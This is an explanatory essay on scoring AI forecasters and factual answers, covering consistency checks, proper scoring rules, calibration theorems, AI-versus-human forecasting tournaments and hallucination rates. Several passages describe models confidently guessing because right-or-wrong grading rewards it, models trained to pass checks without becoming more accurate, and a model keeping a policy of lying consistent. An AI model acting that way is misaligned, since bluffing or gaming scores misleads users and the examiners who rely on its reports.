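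Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and compared the results with Brier scores on questions whose answers had since become known. One of their measures of inconsistency was the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This profit is larger for contradictions near certainty. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 in an event and its negation allow more than five times as much profit as 0.5 and 0.6, although the sum of each pair differs from 1 by the same amount.

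The best predictor by this measure was the rule for conditional credences:

Cr(A) × Cr(B | A) = Cr(A and B)

Across forecasters, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with inaccuracy on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke it more tended to be more accurate. For all ten checks together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the relationship exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The checks may help rank forecasters, but they can't establish that a particular coherent forecast is accurate.

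Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the trader's profit. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Easwaran and Fitelson's trick coin example suggests why accuracy didn't reliably improve, since coherence alone doesn't determine which of two conflicting credences to change. A 2026 workshop paper by Juliana Li and Diya Sreedhar, *Outcome-free arbitrage audits and coherence repairs for LLM forecasters*, also covers detecting and repairing such conflicts.

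A forecaster that answers 50% to everything is useless, but it satisfies seven of the ten rules, including those for negation and rewording. It fails the rule for conditional credences because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, which may partly explain why that rule was a better sign of skill. Training a model to pass the checks could likewise make it more consistent but no more accurate. Paleka and colleagues suggest having another AI search for checks that the model is likely to fail.

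Consistency tests are easiest to pass within a single conversation. A model that has put the chance of a blockade at 35% only has to subtract this from 100% to answer the opposite question consistently, even if the 35% was a guess. The low failure rates that Filbry and colleagues found within conversations are therefore weaker evidence of good beliefs than the same rates across separate conversations would be. Separate conversations also make it harder for a model to keep an improvised lie consistent. But a model with a settled false belief or policy of lying about something could still give matching answers every time.

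## Scoring a machine's beliefs against the facts

To catch a model's false but consistent belief, someone has to compare its credences with what actually happens, usually over many cases. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she may still have judged well, because about three in ten such days should be dry.

### Two forecasters and twenty days

Suppose Hugo and Vera forecast rain for the same twenty days, and it rains on ten of them. Hugo says 50% every day. Vera says 90% on ten days, and it rains on nine of those. On the other ten days she says 10%, and it rains on one. Both have perfect calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often it rains. But Hugo's forecasts can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Vera's forecasts also have resolution, meaning that they separate rainy days from dry ones.

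The Brier score reflects both qualities. If we count only the squared error of the credence in rain, Hugo's penalty is 0.25 every day. Vera's is 0.01 on the 18 days that go as she expected and 0.81 on the two that don't, for an average of 0.09.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

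To calculate the calibration error and resolution, we group the days by forecast. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each day's forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency of rain. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. If it rains on a fraction r of all days, uncertainty is r × (1 − r), which is also the score of someone who forecasts r every day.

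| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Vera: 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Exaggerated: 100% when Vera says 90%, 0% when she says 10% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Backwards: 10% when Vera says 90%, 90% when she says 10% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Anyone who knew the backwards forecaster's record could reverse the forecasts and get Vera's score. A developer can often correct a model's poor calibration in the same way, with a conversion table based on its past forecasts. No table can improve Hugo's forecasts, because he gives the same forecast on wet days and dry ones.

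The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare scores from different sets of questions. In a place where it rains on one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day scores 0.09. That equals Vera's score, but it requires knowing only how often it rains there.

### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster expects her best score from stating her real credence. If her credence is p and she states q, her expected penalty is

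p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and the other term is smallest when q equals p. Counting how often a forecast falls on the right side of 50% is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who thinks rain is 51% likely loses nothing by saying 99%.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes a forecaster by −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happened. Hugo's penalty is 1 bit a day and Vera's averages 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between Vera's forecasts and the weather.

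The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier rule does. Someone who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a logarithmic penalty of 6.6 bits. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty would hardly change, but the logarithmic penalty would double. The forecaster who exaggerates Vera's figures has a respectable Brier score of 0.10 but an infinite logarithmic penalty, because she twice gave probability 0 to what happened. This severity is useful where false certainty would be disastrous, but less so where a typing error could ruin a long record.

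### Calibration without knowledge

A Bayesian weather forecaster is certain that her predictions will match the frequencies in the long run. The statistician Philip Dawid proved this in 1982 for any coherent forecaster who conditions on each day's weather. Each day, she expects the outcome, counted as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, to equal her forecast on average, so she expects the differences to cancel out over time. She must be equally certain about any series of days she could pick out beforehand, such as Mondays or days that follow rain.

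A reasoner who settled on a 30% chance of heads for a fair coin was sure that about 30% of the tosses would land heads, but half of them did. Poor calibration over a long record is therefore strong evidence against a reasoner's whole model of the process.

Good calibration is much weaker evidence in her favour. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days, even if an opponent who knows her method chooses the weather. She only has to pick her forecasts partly at random, so that the opponent can't know today's forecast before choosing today's weather.

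Foster later published a simple version. The forecaster announces only multiples of 10% and records how often it has rained after each. If one of these numbers matches its record so far, she announces it. If not, every number has been either too low or too high. Since 0% can't be too high and 100% can't be too low, there must be two neighboring numbers where the lower one has been too low and the higher one too high.

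Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when a forecaster gave a 40% chance of rain, and on fewer than 50% of the days when she gave a 50% chance. She tosses a weighted coin to choose between these two forecasts. Rain would make the record for 40% worse and the record for 50% better, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right weights, the expected effects roughly cancel whatever the weather does. In the long run, her forecasts match the frequencies to within about the spacing of her forecast scale, even though she uses only her past forecasts and their outcomes.

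If wet and dry days alternated, this method could settle on forecasts near 50% and miss the pattern. An examiner could catch this by looking only at even-numbered days, but adding more such tests doesn't solve the problem. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test uses a limited run of forecasts and outcomes, and someone who knew the true probabilities would almost surely pass it, then an ignorant forecaster can almost surely pass it too. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that cheating is much harder when the forecaster is compared with an informed rival on the same events.

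### AI forecasters against the best people

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that forecasters have to compete on a common set of questions, because a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were like "will the sun rise tomorrow morning". The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests of this kind. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

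Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score. On its usual scale, a deficit of 20 points means that the bots typically assigned the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A deficit of 0.26 points means about 0.25% less. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer gap would appear by chance about 94% of the time, so the summer result is a tie, although a small difference in skill could go unnoticed with so few questions. The professionals answered only 99 of the 297 questions in the spring round, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

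Four of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot in the summer, even though some of the 274 bots should have placed well by luck. Pooling more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, bots have done better still. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, according to de Neufville, who works with the company, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer cup, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. In September AI systems finished first and second, according to the news agency AFP in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and an AI won the cup for the first time.

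An entrant's rank in a forecasting tournament depends partly on how many questions it answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a simpler bot, built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring cup. That put it in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd when compared with only the 54 people who had answered most of the questions.

ForecastBench compares machines' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'. The best system came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction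 markets, and in preliminary results 17 entries did so on questions generated from data such as share prices.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty, but the institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the machines are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, which would be a better test. The Metaculus results don't have this problem, because people and bots there answer the same questions in the same season. Those results also show the best machines roughly level with the best people.

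For market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, so a program could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters on the site in August. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none beat it reliably. Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since 500 forecasters with no advantage over the market would produce about 25 apparent winners at the usual 5% threshold. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Their forecasts are therefore good, but the scores don't show how much either added to the information already in the price.

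In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. He also asks how far AI's success at forecasting extends to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score because if the condition never comes true, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

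### How often models guess

For questions about established facts, an examiner can also measure whether a model knows when to decline. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. The rate comes from the firm's AA-Omniscience test and covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

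rate = wrong answers / all questions without a correct answer

If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean that it got about 24 wrong and declined 16. The rate therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers were false. In late October, the firm's article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

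A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. In a September table in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and scored 43 on an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Those figures imply that it gave about 24 wrong answers per hundred questions and declined only about nine, so it guessed on around 73% of the questions it didn't get right.

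Even a model with perfect judgement would have a rate above zero. Suppose it answers 70 of 100 questions, each with a well-calibrated credence of 80%, and declines the other 30. It will get about 56 right and 14 wrong, so its rate will be about 14/(14 + 30), or 32%. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model's credence in it was 80% or 1%. To separate a reasonable risk from a fabrication, an examiner would have to ask for the credence as well and grade it with a proper scoring rule.

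### How training affects calibration

During pre-training, developers grade a model's predictions of text with the logarithmic score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this encourages calibration. If the continuations a model rated highly probable came up less often than it predicted, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score, and training tends to find such simple improvements. The paper also reproduces OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities for the answers were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward good responses, and less so afterwards.

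Rewarding a model for right answers can make the probabilities of its words differ from its credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 60% in answer A and 40% in answer B, and each answer is right that often. If it picks answers at random with those probabilities and gets a point for each right one, it averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points. If it always answers A, it averages 0.6. Training on that reward therefore pushes the probability of saying A towards 100%. The model may still have a credence of 60% that it could state when asked, but an observer can no longer read it from the probabilities of its words.

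*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Mehul Damani and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward so that a model is scored on both its answer and its stated confidence q. The model gets one point if the answer is right and loses the Brier penalty for q either way. If the answer has a probability p of being right, reporting q = p gives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². The average is therefore highest when the model gives its most probable answer and states its actual credence in it. Training with this reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas training with ordinary rewards made calibration worse.

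The logarithmic score is proper, but it would not have been safe here. With natural logarithms, a model that was 50% sure would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points for an honest answer, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence.

### Whether grading rewards guessing

Calibration after pre-training doesn't prevent hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gave a statistical argument that calibration guarantees some hallucination. A model with no information about a person's birthday could give each date a probability of 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated, but nearly every date it produced would be wrong. The later paper extends the argument. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The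 number of facts that appear once indicates how many others don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

Developers could then train the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked each answer simply right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under that scoring, guessing a birthday gets 1/365 of a point on average, while declining to answer gets zero. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one that knows the same facts but admits when it is unsure. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

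They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with credence p in its answer should give it when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) Setting t = 0 removes the penalty and gives the usual right-or-wrong grading.

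The answer to one such question shows only whether the model's credence is above t, so an examiner learns less from it than from a stated probability. But the format can be used to test anything with a right answer, including software repairs. Kalai and colleagues want it used in existing benchmarks, because they think a separate hallucination test would do little to change what developers aim for.

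*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes up this argument and adds other causes, including training on human feedback that rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised a commercial objection in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025). He argued that if a chatbot declined to answer 30% of questions, many users would leave for one that sounded sure. Developers may therefore have a reason to reward guessing even if every benchmark penalizes it.

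Right-or-wrong grading may encourage guessing, but it evidently doesn't force developers to build models that guess. Google's and OpenAI's models compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their guessing rates in autumn 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%.

Some of the grading has also changed. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its factual test 15% of the weight in its main ranking, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. Even the 5% weight can strongly discourage guessing. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. If the firm simply adds the weighted percentages, a wrong answer to one of the declined questions would lower the model's score by 0.125 points, while a right answer would raise it by only about 0.023. To maximize its score, the model should therefore answer only if it is more than about 84% sure.

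### Where scoring breaks down

A model can score well on past events because it has already seen the outcome. It might find the answer through a search engine, or in an article dated earlier than it was written. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes how such leaks undermined earlier claims that machines had caught up with people. ForecastBench avoids this problem by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, as Epoch AI points out. For established facts, the best protection is to keep the test private. Artificial Analysis removed publicly available questions from its factual test, and 60% of its main ranking now relies on private questions or answers.

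The choice of questions can favour one side even when nothing leaks. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a complaint that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where a machine benefits from quick access to data. Using that data is a real ability, but it might not carry over to predicting whether a new kind of treaty will last. Early results can also mislead. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by April as more outcomes became known.

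When questions have a deadline, scoring the answered ones too early can rank the worse forecaster first. Suppose 100 questions ask whether various things will happen by the end of December, and 30 of them do, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about 15 questions have an answer, and every answer is yes, because a question can't be answered "no" before the deadline. On those questions, a forecaster who said 30% each time has a Brier score of 0.49, and one who said 90% has 0.01 (lower is better). In January, when all the questions have answers, their scores are 0.21 and 0.57.

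Other questions never get an answer. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which tracks political forecasts by people and three AI companies, notes that Metaculus annuls some questions and sometimes records a result later than the event. An examiner who relied on the recorded date could credit a machine with predicting something that had already happened. Forecasts about 2050 can't be scored yet, and a good record on questions that close within months is only indirect evidence of their accuracy.

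Many of the answers that a model is scored against also depend on somebody's judgement. The reference ranges for the breast cancer case came from an expert panel, and Artificial Analysis had to revise ambiguous and faulty questions in its test. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a model that is certain of every correct answer gets a Brier score of 0.05 and an infinite logarithmic penalty, while a model that shares the examiners' mistakes does better. Kalai and colleagues found that several of the benchmarks they checked use a language model as the grader, and they warn that the grader may sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct.
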